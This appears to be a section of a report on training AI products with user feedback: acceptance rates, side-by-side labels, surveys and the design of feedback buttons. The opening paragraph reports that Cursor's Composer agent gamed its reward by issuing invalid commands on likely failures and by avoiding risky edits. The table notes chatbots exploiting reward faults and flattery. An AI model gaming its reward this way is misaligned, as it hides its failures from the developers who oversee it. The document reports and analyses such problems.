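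Cursor's agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which biased the data by removing its failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

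Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because they have work to finish and will object if the agent doesn't do it. That works for failures users notice quickly. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, so a security flaw discovered months later wouldn't affect the reward.

Evidence that acceptance reflects productivity comes mostly from programmers' own reports. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot, compared usage data with survey answers. Acceptance rate was more closely related to programmers' self-reported productivity than were measures of how much accepted code survived. The study suggests that a programmer can benefit from a rough draft even after rewriting most of it. If so, GitHub's switch to measuring retained characters undervalues such drafts, since little of their text remains.

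*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that scientists who accept more lines of code at once tend to report higher productivity, with a correlation of 0.28. The survey didn't establish how much of that code they later changed. Both results are observational, and people who like a tool may both accept more of its suggestions and overrate its benefits. Neither study shows that training a model to raise acceptance would make programmers finish more work.

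### Asking users inside the product

A company can also occasionally interrupt users to ask for a label, as OpenAI does with side-by-side choices in ChatGPT. Google does the same in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and says it does this to learn which outputs users find most helpful. Like other preference labels, these choices compare answers to the same question, but the person choosing also knows what they needed.

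The quality of these choices is harder to control. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on a public website where the French government collects such comparisons, warns that some people may not read both answers and that a faster answer may seem better. Forcing a choice also hides cases where neither answer is good. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains of having to choose between two wrong answers and, another time, between two identical ones. An option to reject both would record those cases. Even careful users may choose the more flattering answer.

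Recommendation platforms have more experience with another kind of question, the short survey. They ask a random sample of users about one post or video, such as whether it was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. In the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys. Because the platform chooses whom to ask, the most active users don't dominate the data as they do with likes, although people can still ignore the question.

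The predictions are weak for individual answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual responses, so the model explained only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied by topic and user, so they might need extra surveys where it did badly. Even so, weak predictions can improve a feed that ranks huge numbers of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

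The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Platforms often got different results from "Do you like this post?" than from "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales most people chose four or five, so YouTube offered several grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms reported that predicted survey answers were related to whether users kept coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

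A chatbot company could use such surveys to collect the random sample of labels that prediction-powered inference needs. This is an inference from how other platforms work, since none of the chatbot companies discussed here has said that it does this.

### Making feedback easier to give and to interpret

The design of a feedback button affects what the log records. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products that use generative AI and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They also asked 24 eBay staff to assess existing designs and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

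All the participants noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons below an answer, but some thought they were rating the text they had just received, while others thought they were rating the whole feature. Interpretations varied even more when the AI produced both text and a list of products. A reward model trained on these ratings could therefore penalise good text because the user disliked the products below it. Frik and colleagues recommend a label that names what is being rated, such as "Share feedback on image", and separate icons for different parts of an answer where possible.

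Participants who had to report something serious, such as a harmful answer, often skipped the thumbs buttons and looked in a menu for a way to report it. They saw the thumbs as a vote on whether an answer was useful. A company that trains only on thumbs ratings may therefore miss some of the worst failures, even when users are willing to report them. The study recommends a separate "Report a problem" option.

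Most participants liked choosing from a short list of possible problems, with a text box for details. They found a list of eight manageable, but many didn't realise they could select more than one. Technical categories also confused them. They took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and some weren't sure how "stereotyping or bias" could apply to eBay. Some participants thought the text box was only for problems missing from the list, so the form should make clear that they can use it to explain any problem.

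The way products asked for feedback would also make logs hard to compare. Some products asked for both praise and complaints on their websites but only for complaints on phones. If a company pooled these records, its chatbot would seem to do worse on phones even if the answers were equally good. Most products also asked for more detail about bad answers than good ones.

The prototype test was small, and participants imagined the problems instead of running into them. The study measured whether people understood the form but didn't test whether their feedback improved a model. Clearer buttons would reduce mistakes about what a reaction means, but many users, whether satisfied or dissatisfied, would still not leave a reaction.

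### The designs compared

The table sets out the designs. The random survey is established on recommendation platforms, and the other five have documented uses in AI products.

| Design | Role of the log | Role of the label or experiment | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward among several | Predicts user reactions | Labels train the helpfulness and safety rewards | The chatbot exploits faults that the labels don't cover |
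| Choosing cases | Supplies real and difficult conversations | Annotators judge the answers | Failures without complaints get too few labels |
| Release check | Predicts or records reactions to a new version | An A/B test compares versions, and experts look for faults | Short tests miss slow harm, and users may approve of flattery |
| Training on accepted code | Supplies the reward | A/B tests and standard tests check new versions | Programmers accept code that is faulty or saves no time |
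| Side-by-side question | Supplies the user's own request | The user's choice is the label | Users choose carelessly, or both answers are bad |
| Random survey | Supplies behaviour for predicting other users' answers | A random sample of users gives the labels | Predictions are weak, and some users don't reply |
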